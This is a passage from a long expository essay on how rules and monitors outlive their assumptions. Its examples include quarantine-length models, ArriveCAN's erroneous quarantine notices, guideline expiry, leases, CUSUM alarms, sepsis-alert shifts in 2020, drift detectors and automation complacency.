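|---|---|---|
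| Elapsed time | A 14-day quarantine | The danger has passed by then |
| A measurement | A negative virus test | Somebody takes the test, and it detects the infection |
| A count | Knight Capital's counter of shares traded | The counter still applies to the orders the program sends |
| A message | The laboratory's release code | Somebody knows that sending it is their job |

Elapsed time is the only end condition in the table that requires no one to act. A message is the least reliable, because the sender may leave, forget, or never learn that they have to send it. Until the code arrives, the laboratory's rule is satisfied only because its condition has not been met.

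### How long a quarantine should last

A quarantine with a fixed length relies on estimates of how long the disease takes to appear and how likely people are to have caught it. If $p$ is the chance that an exposed person has an infection that will cause symptoms, and $F(t)$ is the share of incubation periods that last no longer than $t$ days, the residual risk after $t$ days without symptoms is approximately

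$$R(t) = p\,[1 - F(t)]$$

For COVID-19, Lauer, Grantz and colleagues (2020), in *The Incubation Period of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)*, estimated $F$ from 181 confirmed cases outside the Chinese province of Hubei. They took the cases from news and public health reports and recorded when each person could have been exposed and when symptoms could have begun. They then fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the incubation period follows a bell curve. The median was 5.1 days and the dispersion was 1.52, which means that about two-thirds of incubation periods fall between $5.1/1.52$ and $5.1\times1.52$ days, or roughly 3.4 and 7.8. In symbols,

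$$F(t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(t/5.1)}{\ln 1.52}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The table applies this formula to 10,000 people who each have a 1 in 100 chance of infection, so about 100 of them will develop symptoms. The last column divides the 10,000 extra days of confinement by the number of cases that would appear during the extra day.

| Days completed | Incubation periods still longer | Cases yet to appear | Cases that appear in one more day | Days of confinement per extra case |
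|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 52 | 17 | 590 |
| 7 | 22% | 22 | 8.4 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 5.4% | 5.4 | 2.1 | 4,800 |
| 14 | 0.8% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 34,000 |
| 21 | 0.04% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 800,000 |

The eighth day of confinement catches almost 30 times as many cases as the fifteenth. The bottom row is the least reliable, since it depends on the far tail of a curve fitted to data from 181 people. Lauer and colleagues allowed for this uncertainty by averaging over many plausible curves, and expected 21.2 missed cases after 7 days, 1.0 after 14 and 0.1 after 21. Near the pessimistic end of their range, a 14-day period would miss 4.8 cases. They concluded that the evidence supported 14 days but that a longer period might be sensible in extreme situations, such as when a health worker is exposed without protective equipment. Their estimates cover only people who develop symptoms.

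The formula gives a quarantine length only after somebody chooses an acceptable risk. Suppose a health authority accepts a risk of about 0.8 in 10,000, which is what remains after a 14-day quarantine for someone with a 1 in 100 chance of infection. If that chance, $p$, then falls while the accepted risk stays the same, the formula gives a shorter quarantine.

| Chance of infection at exposure | Quarantine that leaves the same risk |
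|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.6 days |
| Below about 1 in 12,600 | None |
| Zero | None |

When the hazard falls tenfold, the justified length of quarantine falls by only about a third, because most of the days are needed to catch cases with long incubation periods. If the hazard disappears, the residual risk is zero from the start, and quarantine cannot reduce it. A fixed 14-day rule does not depend on $p$, so even after the disease has died out, it will still impose 14 days of confinement on anyone who meets its entry condition.

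In December 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Options to Reduce Quarantine for Contacts of Persons with SARS-CoV-2 Infection*, which offered local authorities two alternatives to the 14-day quarantine. People without symptoms could leave after 10 days, or after 7 with a negative test from a sample taken in the 48 hours before release. Both groups had to watch for symptoms and take precautions such as wearing masks until day 14. The CDC used a model to estimate how much of an infected person's total transmission would happen after release.

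| Length | Test before release | Transmission still to come, median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | None (not offered) | 10.7% (10.3–22.1) |
| 7 days | Negative laboratory test (RT-PCR) | 4.0% (2.3–8.6) |
| 7 days | Negative antigen test | 5.5% (3.1–11.9) |
| 10 days | None | 1.4% (0.1–10.6) |
| 14 days | None | 0.1% (0.0–3.0) |

These percentages are not directly comparable with Lauer and colleagues' figures, which count people who have yet to develop symptoms, but they show why the test that ends a quarantine has to be separate from anything done at the beginning. In modelling that the CDC cited, a test near the end substantially reduced the estimated risk, while adding one on entry brought little further benefit. Early in an infection, there may not be enough virus for a test to detect.

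The 7-day option also has a sensible backup. If the laboratory never returns a result, the person can still leave after 10 days.

The 14-day rule still left the least risk for anyone who obeyed it. The CDC argued for shorter options partly because a long quarantine causes hardship, and people may ignore it or decline to name their contacts. A small improvement in compliance could offset the risk added by a shorter quarantine. Suppose that 75 per cent of infected people obey a 14-day order and the rest transmit as if there were no order. About 25.1 per cent of the original transmission remains. A 10-day order does equally well if 76 per cent obey it, since $24 + 0.76 \times 1.4 \approx 25.1$. If the residual risk after 10 days is 10.6 per cent, the top of the CDC's range, rather than 1.4 per cent, compliance would have to reach about 84 per cent. The CDC said only that shorter quarantines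 might improve compliance and that authorities would need to evaluate this.

### Revoking an order that should not exist

Canada's pandemic rules exempted fully vaccinated travellers from a 14-day quarantine. Travellers submitted their details through ArriveCAN, a Canada Border Services Agency app. In the summer of 2022, the app wrongly told about 10,200 of them to quarantine. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023) explains how this happened and why it took so long to correct.

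Version 3.0 of the app, released on 28 June, had a fault on Apple devices. If users selected the travellers for a trip, saved the form and came back later to finish it, the app never calculated whether those travellers were exempt from quarantine. It stored the default value, "false", in the field "quarantine_exempted". Later steps treated this default as a decision that the travellers needed to quarantine, although the app had no evidence that they did.

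Border officers correctly let the travellers in without telling them to quarantine. They used a separate program, which made its own assessment and did not display the faulty field. The field changed only if an officer altered something on the screen, and the officers had no reason to do so because the screen showed the travellers as exempt. ArriveCAN then sent the travellers notifications and emails telling them to quarantine and report on their health, or risk fines of up to $5,000. It also passed the false value to the Public Health Agency of Canada, whose staff could telephone people who did not respond.

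The border agency said it identified the fault on 14 July and fixed it by 20 July. The public health agency emailed the affected travellers on 26 July, four weeks after the faulty release, and again on 4 August. For anyone who had arrived before 12 July, the 14 days were already over by the first email, so their orders would have expired before anyone revoked them.

Travellers could object through a contact page that the notifications led to. It had a 24-hour telephone line and a form for vaccinated people who had received quarantine notices. The form had been there since at least 27 April, so the agency had considered this kind of error before the release. Agents told callers to ignore the notices, update the app and explain their situation when a public health officer rang. In reply to a parliamentary question, the government said it encouraged travellers to answer such calls and give factual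 answers or follow the official's recommendations (openparliament.ca, 2022). That official's records would have shown that the traveller had to quarantine. The telephone advice could reassure a caller, but it did not correct the record or prevent the same error for other travellers.

The Office concluded that the border agency had broken the Privacy Act by failing to take all reasonable steps to keep the information accurate. The agency had run more than 1,800 test cases and 2,700 regression tests before the release, but it had not tested rigorously enough for the errors that would hurt people most. It had relied on officers to catch mistakes, but their decisions did not control the notifications. The agency pointed out that general monitoring would probably have missed the fault because it affected only 0.5 per cent of submissions. The Office accepted this but found that the agency had been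 too slow to act on complaints from vaccinated travellers, which it thought should have led to a correction within days.

The agency disagreed with the finding and at first refused to correct its database. It said that the border measures had ended, that nobody was using the data, and that the records would be deleted after two years. The Office replied that other parts of government might still rely on the false values, for instance to issue fines. On 30 May 2023, the day the Commissioner's special report went to Parliament, the agency told the Office that it had corrected the values.

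This order never had a valid reason, so an exit condition that checked whether the reason had lapsed would have had nothing to check. Ending the order meant revoking it everywhere it was held, including the app, the emails already sent, the border agency's database and the public health agency's records. The Office recommended that an adverse decision take effect only after an identifiable person has actively made it, and never by default. That would have stopped these notices, but an officer would also have had to confirm each real quarantine.

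### How quickly medical guidance ages

Many standing instructions have no expiry date, and people keep following them until someone reviews them. Medicine has unusually good evidence on how long such instructions stay valid, because researchers can compare old guidelines with newer trials.

*Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001) was an early attempt to measure how long guidelines stay valid. In it, Shekelle and colleagues assessed 17 guidelines that a US government agency had published. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, they estimated that no more than 90 per cent were still valid after 3.6 years and that about half were outdated after 5.8 years. They recommended reassessing guidelines every three years. According to the agency's own record of the project, AHRQ (2002), almost half of the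 guidelines should be withdrawn and only three were valid enough to stay in circulation unchanged.

Guidelines seem to go out of date faster as they age. Shekelle and colleagues estimated that 90 per cent were still valid after 3.6 years but only about half after 5.8 years. At a constant rate, about 84 per cent would still have been valid at 5.8 years. A guideline that has aged well for three years may therefore be unsafe to rely on for another three, though 17 guidelines are too few to establish how the rate changes over time.

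McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, followed 1,182 recommendations from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidelines in England. The guidelines were "living", meaning that staff searched for new evidence every week and updated individual recommendations when something changed. The median recommendation lasted 739 days before it was updated or withdrawn, much less than the median of 60 months that an earlier analysis found for ordinary NICE guidelines. The median was 335 days for recommendations on drugs and 775 days for those on other treatments.

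Some of this difference comes from the method. NICE staff were looking for reasons to make changes, and the count included minor edits such as corrected links, so a recommendation counted as changed had not necessarily become wrong. Recommendations based on quantitative evidence lasted less time than those based on a committee's consensus, with medians of 321 and 739 days. The gap probably reflects the flow of new trials more than the quality of the recommendations. Even so, three-quarters of the recommendations had been removed or changed within 781 days, well before a three-year review would have been due.

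Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues (2001), in *When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?*, had already warned about fixed review dates. A scheduled update can waste money in a slow-moving field, and in a fast-moving one the guideline may go out of date before the review is due. The COVID-19 figures support reviewing drug advice more often than advice on rehabilitation, for example. But even a somewhat mistimed review date prompts someone to check the guideline, and many documents lack one. *Invisible Pursuit*, a review of policies on the care of vulnerable young infants in poorer countries, found that only 2 of 13 guidelines and 2 of 21 guidance documents specified when an update was due.

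Updates can also be slow. In *Updated recommendations*, a study of nine revised NICE guidelines, the median gap between versions was 7.2 years. If those guidelines aged as quickly as the American ones, more than half would have been outdated before their replacements appeared.

A stricter approach gives the guideline an end date. The German *S3 guideline on sepsis* (2025) is valid from 30 April 2025 to 30 April 2030, and five years is the longest period it allows. Somebody has to act to keep it in force after that, so it can't stay in force just because nobody has removed it.

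### Leases and sunset clauses

Computer scientists use the same idea on a scale of seconds in leases, the expiring permissions that AWS's servers relied on. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed them for networks in which many client computers keep local copies of files from a central server. A local copy saves time but becomes stale if somebody changes the original.

A client could check with the server before every use that its copy of a file is current, but this creates a lot of traffic. Alternatively, the server could notify the client whenever the file changes, as in a system called Andrew. If a network failure blocked the notice, Andrew's server allowed the change anyway, and the client might keep using its old copy. Andrew's clients contacted the server every ten minutes to limit how long this could last.

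Under Gray and Cheriton's scheme, the server gives the client a lease on a file for, say, ten seconds. Until the lease expires, nobody can change the file without the client's approval, so the client can use its copy freely. After that, the client has to ask again. If another user wants to save a new version and the client has crashed, the server accepts the change once the lease expires, so the delay is never longer than the lease.

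Renewals cost messages, but surprisingly few. With $N$ clients that each read a file $R$ times a second, and a lease that lasts $t_c$ seconds at the client, the server handles

$$\frac{2NR}{1 + R\,t_c}$$

renewal messages a second. Gray and Cheriton measured $R = 0.864$ on a working system. A ten-second lease makes the denominator 9.64, which cuts the traffic to about a tenth of what it would be with no lease. Total traffic on the server was then only 4.5 per cent higher than with a permission that never expired. Tripling the lease to 30 seconds would save little more and would make everyone wait longer after a crash. The measurements came from one client recompiling a program, and leases had seen little practical use at the time, so the exact figures matter less than the shape of the trade-off.

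A lease replaces the assumption that a notice will arrive with an assumption about clocks. If the server's clock runs fast or the client's runs slow, the server may accept a change while the client still treats its lease as valid. Errors in the opposite direction only cause unnecessary renewals. Gray and Cheriton argued that the exchange was worth making because bad clocks were much rarer than crashes and lost messages, and easier to detect.

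In law, a sunset clause ends a measure on a set date unless the authorities renew it. Canada's pandemic border rules worked similarly. The government issued 80 emergency orders between February 2020 and September 2022, and the border agency described a renewal cycle of 30 or 60 days. Each renewal gave officials a chance to ask whether the restrictions were still necessary. Readers cannot tell from the number of orders how carefully officials considered this, and if officials renew a measure out of habit, it can last almost as easily as one with no end date.

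Frequent renewal also meant frequent software changes. The agency produced 177 further releases of ArriveCAN in two and a half years to keep up with changing requirements, and said that this had "forced compromises to established best practices". The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada was not convinced that this excused the quarantine error, because the agency had not identified any new order that caused it.

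### When renewal fails

The obvious objection to expiry is that an order may lapse while the danger remains. The official who should renew the order may be ill, or the outage that makes the order necessary may also block the renewal. During the DynamoDB failure at AWS, leases expired because the outage blocked their renewal.

How serious this is depends on what expires. Gray and Cheriton's leases are permissions. When one lapses, the client has to stop and check with the server, so a failed renewal causes a delay but nobody uses an outdated file. AWS also had delays, which were large because so many leases had lapsed at once. A quarantine is a restriction, and when a restriction lapses by mistake, people do the dangerous thing it was meant to prevent. A guideline is somewhere in between. Advice on sepsis will not become false overnight on 30 April 2030, and a doctor with no valid guideline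 may do worse than one whose guideline is slightly out of date.

A rough calculation helps with restrictions. Let $h$ be the chance that the hazard is still present on the expiry date, $f$ the chance that renewal then fails, and $L$ the harm if the restriction lapses. Let $g$ be the chance that nobody lifts an order without an expiry date after the hazard has gone, and $C$ the cost of leaving it in place. Expiry is the better default if

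$$h f L < (1 - h)\, g\, C$$

Suppose a water company tells a town to boil its tap water after a sewage leak, and expects a 10 per cent chance that the water will still be unsafe in two weeks. Its staff forget to renew such notices 2 per cent of the time and forget to lift them 20 per cent of the time. If the notice expires after two weeks unless renewed, the expected harm from ending it too early is $0.002L$. If it stays in force until lifted, the expected harm from keeping it unnecessarily is $0.18C$. Expiry is therefore better unless ending the notice too early would be more than 90 times as bad as keeping it unnecessarily, which could easily be true if the contaminant kills people.

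Gray and Cheriton allowed clients to renew leases early, which leaves time to recover if a renewal fails. They noted that an idle client would then keep renewing leases on files it was not using. A restriction that a computer renews automatically has the same problem, and it is worse because the restriction will last as long as the computer runs. Renewal protects against a lapsed assumption only if it depends on new evidence, such as another water sample.

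An order can also expire in stages. The CDC's shorter options ended confinement on day 7 or day 10 but kept masks and symptom checks until day 14, so a mistaken release would have done less harm. For the boil-water notice, the company could keep the order in force on the expiry date and have the system call a named manager, who must produce a recent test result or order a test. The notice would then no longer end automatically, and this method works only if the manager still has the job and answers the phone. It is probably still the safer choice when the contaminant is deadly, but the notice can expire automatically if the worst likely outcome is a bad taste.

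## Why unexpected observations draw no response

A renewal date gives someone a reason to look for new evidence. Between renewal dates, a system may record clear evidence that an assumption has lapsed without anyone acting on it. For example, Knight Capital's software sent 97 emails about Power Peg before trading opened, and data from the Turkish Airlines 737 contained 148 false height readings.

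### An empty plaza

Suppose the laboratory's owners put a people counter on the plaza to prevent dangerous crowding. The expected count is 200 people an hour, with a standard deviation of 15, and the counter sets off an alarm only if the count goes above 500. After the leak, the count drops to zero and stays there for three weeks. The counter is working and the controller stores every zero, but the loudspeakers keep playing the instruction for crowds to move to the north gate.

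The alarm limit is 20 standard deviations above the expected count. There is no lower limit because the designers were worried about people being crushed, which cannot happen in an empty plaza. A lower limit alone would not stop the broadcast, because the broadcasting rule depends only on the quarantine. The controller has categories for "contaminated" and "too crowded" but none for "nobody there to warn", so it can record a count of zero but has no rule for interpreting it.

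The counter's design may also prevent a response. Many sensors send a message only when something happens, such as a person crossing a beam, and the software runs its rules when a message arrives. If nobody crosses the beam, no rule runs. To respond to an absence, the software needs a timer that starts a check at set times. Even then, a count of zero could mean that the plaza is empty or that the counter has failed.

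Software can also treat missing information as a sign that nothing is wrong. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* describes this risk in programs that look for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Depending on how such a program handles missing data, it may rate a patient as low risk because nobody has ordered enough tests. The low rating may lead a doctor to delay the tests that would have raised it. The paper presents this as a theoretical risk and does not measure how often it happens.

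### Detecting the fall

Engineers have a standard tool for the alarm that the plaza lacks. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up shortfalls from one reading to the next, so it can detect a large drop at once and a small one after a while. For a downward shift, the formula is

$$C_t = \max\!\left(0,\; C_{t-1} + \frac{\mu - x_t}{\sigma} - k\right), \qquad C_0 = 0$$

where $x_t$ is the count in hour $t$, $\mu$ is the expected count of 200 and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of 15. The reference value $k$ is half a standard deviation, so $k = 0.5$. The chart subtracts it every hour to keep small random shortfalls from piling up. Because $C_t$ never goes below zero, a busy morning cannot hide a quiet afternoon. The alarm sounds when $C_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$ of 5.

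If the count is zero, the shortfall is $200/15 \approx 13.3$ standard deviations. After one hour,

$$C_1 = 13.3 - 0.5 = 12.8$$

which is well above 5, so the alarm sounds at the end of the first empty hour.

If the average falls by one standard deviation, to 185 people an hour, each hour adds $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ on average, so the total should reach 5 after about ten hours. A table published by the statistical software company SAS gives a more exact average of 10.38 hours. If the average instead slid from 200 to 185 over 20 hours, then, ignoring random variation, nothing would accumulate for the first ten. The total would be 2.75 when the slide ended, and the alarm would sound in the 25th hour.

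While conditions in the plaza are normal, this chart gives a false alarm every 931 hours on average, or about every 39 days if it runs around the clock. The owners can change this rate by moving the threshold, as these figures from SAS show for $k = 0.5$.

| Threshold $h$ | Average hours between false alarms | Average hours to detect a fall of one standard deviation | Average hours to detect a fall of half a standard deviation |
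|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 | 17 |
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 | 27 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 | 38 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 12.4 | 51 |

Raising the threshold by one nearly triples the time between false alarms and delays the detection of a one-standard-deviation fall by only two hours. A plain lower limit does worse. An alarm at any count below 155, three standard deviations under the average, would give a false alarm every 741 hours and take 44 hours to detect the same fall, to 185.

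To detect a fall in the count, the controller would only have to store one number and do a little arithmetic every hour. But someone has to decide beforehand that a fall matters, and the owners bought the counter to detect rises.

The chart also has assumptions. Run-length calculations like these usually treat the readings as independent and normally distributed. Knoth (2024) states this in *Statistical Process Control* for a software package that performs them. On a real plaza, rain keeps people away for several hours in a row, and few people cross at three in the morning. If the true standard deviation were 30 instead of 15, the same chart would give a false alarm about every 27 hours. The owners could set a different expected count for each hour of the week, but a public holiday would then cause a false alarm.

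A count also shows only changes in the number of visitors. If a festival brought 200 visitors an hour who could not understand the broadcast, the chart would stay flat.

### What people overlook

A guard who reads the counter's log might notice the zeros even without an alarm. But people find it harder to learn from something missing than from something present, a tendency psychologists call the feature-positive effect. Researchers first reported it in pigeons in 1969. *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect* (Rassin, 2023) describes an experiment by Newman and colleagues (1980) that firmly established it in humans.

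Newman and colleagues showed participants cards with four symbols each. Participants guessed whether each card was "good", learned the answer, and had to work out the rule. They needed 17.8 trials on average when a card was good because it contained a certain symbol, compared with 62.9 when it was good because the symbol was missing.

One proposed explanation is that people can recognise a symbol they see, but can notice a missing one only if they remember what else could have been there. Rassin points out that researchers have not tested the proposed explanations. His own test found a much smaller effect. He gave 82 students ten pages, each with ten arrangements of symbols, and asked them to find what predicted the appearance of a cat. On average, they solved 2.93 of the five problems in which a symbol's presence was the clue, and 2.52 of the five in which its absence was. Forty per cent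 of the students showed the effect, and 20 per cent did better with absences.

Rassin's students could see all ten arrangements at once and had no time limit, while the 1980 participants saw the cards one at a time. That may be why the students had less trouble with absences, though the two tests differed in other ways. If so, a graph of the past month's counts would help a guard more than a screen showing only the latest count.

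People can also miss something in front of them when they are looking for something else. Drew, Vo and Wolfe (2013) tested radiologists in *The invisible gorilla strikes again*. According to a press release from Brigham and Women's Hospital, they asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules, small growths that may be cancer, in five lung scans with an average of ten nodules each. They inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Eighty-three per cent of the radiologists did not report it, and eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked straight at it.

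Williams and colleagues acknowledge in a follow-up to this work that radiologists never need to find gorillas, so the experiment may reveal little about unusual abnormalities that do matter to patients. Ignoring irrelevant details may even be part of being good at the job. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large one. They interpreted this as a sign of expertise, since the analysts had learned to ignore details that did not help them match prints.

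Studies suggest that expertise offers little protection against missing unexpected items. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 studies with a total of 1,153 participants. On average, 62 per cent of novices and 56 per cent of experts missed the unexpected item. The range of uncertainty included both a moderate benefit from expertise and a slight disadvantage.

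The technician who tests the laboratory's locks and speakers is in a similar position to the radiologists. A zero on the counter's screen has nothing to do with whether a lock works, so the technician may see it and move on. Automation complacency, the tendency to check a machine less carefully after a long reliable run, could make this worse, but these experiments produced the effect without it.

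### Sepsis alerts in spring 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a much larger natural experiment, because it suddenly changed hospitals' mix of patients while their prediction software stayed the same. Many American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted sepsis alerts in four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They used the same alert threshold everywhere, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and lined up the hospitals' records by the date of the first COVID-19 case. The table gives daily averages for some of the weeks.

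| Week starting, in days from the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35 per cent while the number of alerts rose by 43 per cent. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients. Their absence could have raised the share of patients with alerts, but not the total number of alerts. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the daily number would have stayed at about 953. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker, or whom the model scored as sicker.

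The University of Michigan stopped the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported that there were too many. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), who include the chair of the university's committee on clinical AI, explain the decision in a letter titled *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. They call the problem dataset shift, another term for distribution shift. In their account, the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, because a fever that would once have pointed to a bacterial infection could now come from a virus that the model's developers had never seen.

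Some of the extra alerts, which the letter describes as spurious, may have correctly identified people in danger. Wong and colleagues counted alerts but did not measure the model's accuracy, and they note that more than a quarter of hospitalised COVID-19 patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Even correct alerts could have been unhelpful, since hospitals had built their response around bacterial sepsis.

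A CUSUM chart would not have been much faster than the nurses. In the eight weeks before the first cases, the share of patients with alerts averaged about 9.0 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.43 percentage points. An upward CUSUM on the weekly shares, with the plaza's settings, would have signalled in the week that began 14 days after the first case. A chart of the total number of alerts would have signalled a week later, around the time that Michigan acted. Both charts also pool data from 24 hospitals, which smooths out random variation in a way that no single hospital's data could.

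The nurses could notice this shift because it produced extra alerts. Missing alerts would have been harder to spot, as they were at the Boston hospital.

Even extra alerts can be hard to interpret one at a time, because most sepsis alerts are false in normal conditions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, which covers 31,951 hospital stays, found about six false alerts for every true one. A nurse could not tell from one more false alert that anything had changed, so somebody has to count the alerts to notice an increase.

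### Drift detectors and their false alarms

A drift detector does this kind of counting automatically. It compares a recent batch of inputs with a reference set, usually the model's training data, and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than a fixed amount.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often five common detectors give false alarms. He simulated 30 days of monitoring with a public dataset on people's incomes, taking each day's batch from the same data as the reference set, so every alarm was false. The table shows the average number of days with an alarm for three of the detectors.

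| Records per day | Population stability index | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Adversarial validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The population stability index, which banks often use for credit scoring, sorts values into bins and compares the share in each. With ten bins,

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{10}(a_i - e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

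where $a_i$ is the share of the new batch in bin $i$ and $e_i$ is the share of the reference set. By convention, a value above 0.2 counts as drift, whatever the size of the batch. But chance alone makes the index about $9/n$ on average for a batch of $n$ records when the reference set is large. For 50 records this is 0.18, almost at the limit, and for 300 it is 0.03. An engineer who applied the usual limit to a small clinic would therefore get an alarm nearly every day.

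The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two distributions by the largest gap between their cumulative curves. Adversarial validation trains a second model to tell new data from old. When Singh shifted the ages in the data by 5 to 20 years, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the change on up to 90 per cent of days, and adversarial validation on up to 46 per cent. Another detector, maximum mean discrepancy, gave very few false alarms but hardly ever detected the shift.

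Some of Singh's results need confirmation. He tested at the 5 per cent level, which should give about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days even when only one column of data is checked, but he reports 0.4 or fewer for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. He also concludes that a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter when there are many of them, greatly reduced false alarms, but his detailed results show the same number with and without it. The finding about the stability index is more secure because it can be predicted from the arithmetic.

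*AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI after its release, reports a more encouraging result for real differences between hospitals. The researchers compared batches of patients from one hospital with batches from a second, using a corrected Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on 34 features. At the threshold for minor drift, the test raised no false alarms in 100 batches from the original hospital. It detected the second hospital's patients more often as batch size increased, and every time in batches of 500 or more. A small ward might take months to admit that many patients. With only 100 batches tested, the true false-alarm rate could also be as high as about 3 per cent, or roughly one false alarm a month for a daily check.

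Few published reports describe such monitors in routine clinical use, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* describes one at a laboratory that uses a neural network to look for leukaemia cells remaining after treatment. Between May and November 2024, 26 of the laboratory's 874 samples, or 2.97 per cent, set off a drift alert. Staff investigated the alerts and found that most came from unusual individual samples. The laboratory counted deviations as drift only if at least five samples deviated in the same direction on one day, which never happened.

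About one alert a week is manageable for a laboratory that can examine each one. At the same rate per sample, a service handling 10,000 samples a day would have almost 300 alerts to investigate daily. It is also unclear whether the laboratory's rule would detect a real shift, since apparently none occurred during the six months.

An alarm can correctly detect a change that matters little. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services used to decide which chronically ill patients nurses should contact first. In mid-2023, monitoring detected a shift in the model's recorded values of lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme measured in blood tests. The researchers reran the model on past data with and without a correction for the shift. They wrote that a shift in a more important feature could have affected the final score, which suggests that this one had little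 effect.

The opposite mistake is also possible. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* explains that monitoring inputs may miss drift that matters to patients, while monitoring outcomes requires correct diagnoses, which may not be readily available. In spring 2020, for example, the number of patients with a fever might have risen only moderately while what a fever usually indicated changed a great deal.

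Engineers also cannot simply copy an alarm setting from one place to another. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, used CUSUM charts on simulated patients to detect growing differences in a model's error rates between social groups. False alarms and missed shifts depended far more on which simulated set of patients they drew than on which disease the model predicted. They concluded that a threshold tuned on one group of patients does not work for another. Their data were entirely synthetic, but the plaza has the same problem if its owners estimate the standard deviation from an unusually calm month.

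Roy and colleagues also tested a diagnostic for the cause of such differences. It classified all 144 controlled cases correctly. When they gave it the wrong data columns, it identified none of the 48 cases in which the model was at fault, and its output contained no warning. A report of "no problem found" can therefore mean that the monitor was checking the wrong data.

### Inputs that fit no category

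Drift detectors need a batch of data, but some systems have to assess a single input, such as one image from a car's camera. An out-of-distribution detector is designed to recognise an input that differs in kind from the data the model learned from. Many of these detectors use the model's confidence or its internal features.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this approach has a basic flaw. A classifier trained on cats and dogs divides its confidence between those two labels, so the probabilities add up to one even for a picture of an aeroplane. A common detector uses the highest of these probabilities,

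$$s(x) = \max_c\, p(y = c \mid x)$$

and treats a low value as a sign of a strange input. But a blurred cat may get a low value although it belongs, and an aeroplane may get a high one if some part of it happens to resemble what distinguishes dogs from cats.

Other detectors measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested whether such a detector could recognise dogs as new. It scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned the features that would separate them. The researchers report that larger models, more data and an extra "unseen" category did not solve the underlying problem.

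They still accept that these detectors sometimes do reasonably well on standard tests. An engineer who knows which strange inputs to expect can also choose a detector suited to them, but it may not work elsewhere. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the best detector changed with the type of images a system handled.

Recognising that an input is strange is also easier than recognising what is strange about it. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested several detectors on unfamiliar images, including butterflies, handwritten digits and deliberately altered photographs. The detectors separated these well from ordinary images, but their scores for different kinds of unfamiliar image overlapped heavily. Such a score for an image from a car's camera would not distinguish a dirty lens from an unfamiliar vehicle in the road, and the safe response to each might be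 different.

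## Why human supervisors miss a lapsed assumption

When software cannot tell whether its assumptions still hold, designers usually leave that judgement to a person, as Boeing did with pilots on both generations of the 737. Psychologists have named two ways this can go wrong. Automation complacency means checking a system less carefully, as people tend to do after it has worked reliably for a long time. Automation bias means relying on an automated cue, or on the absence of one, instead of other available evidence.

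### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of why people are badly placed to supervise automated systems. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can. They leave operators the tasks they don't know how to automate, which are usually watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

People are poor at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a display for no more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down readings at regular intervals to keep them alert, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

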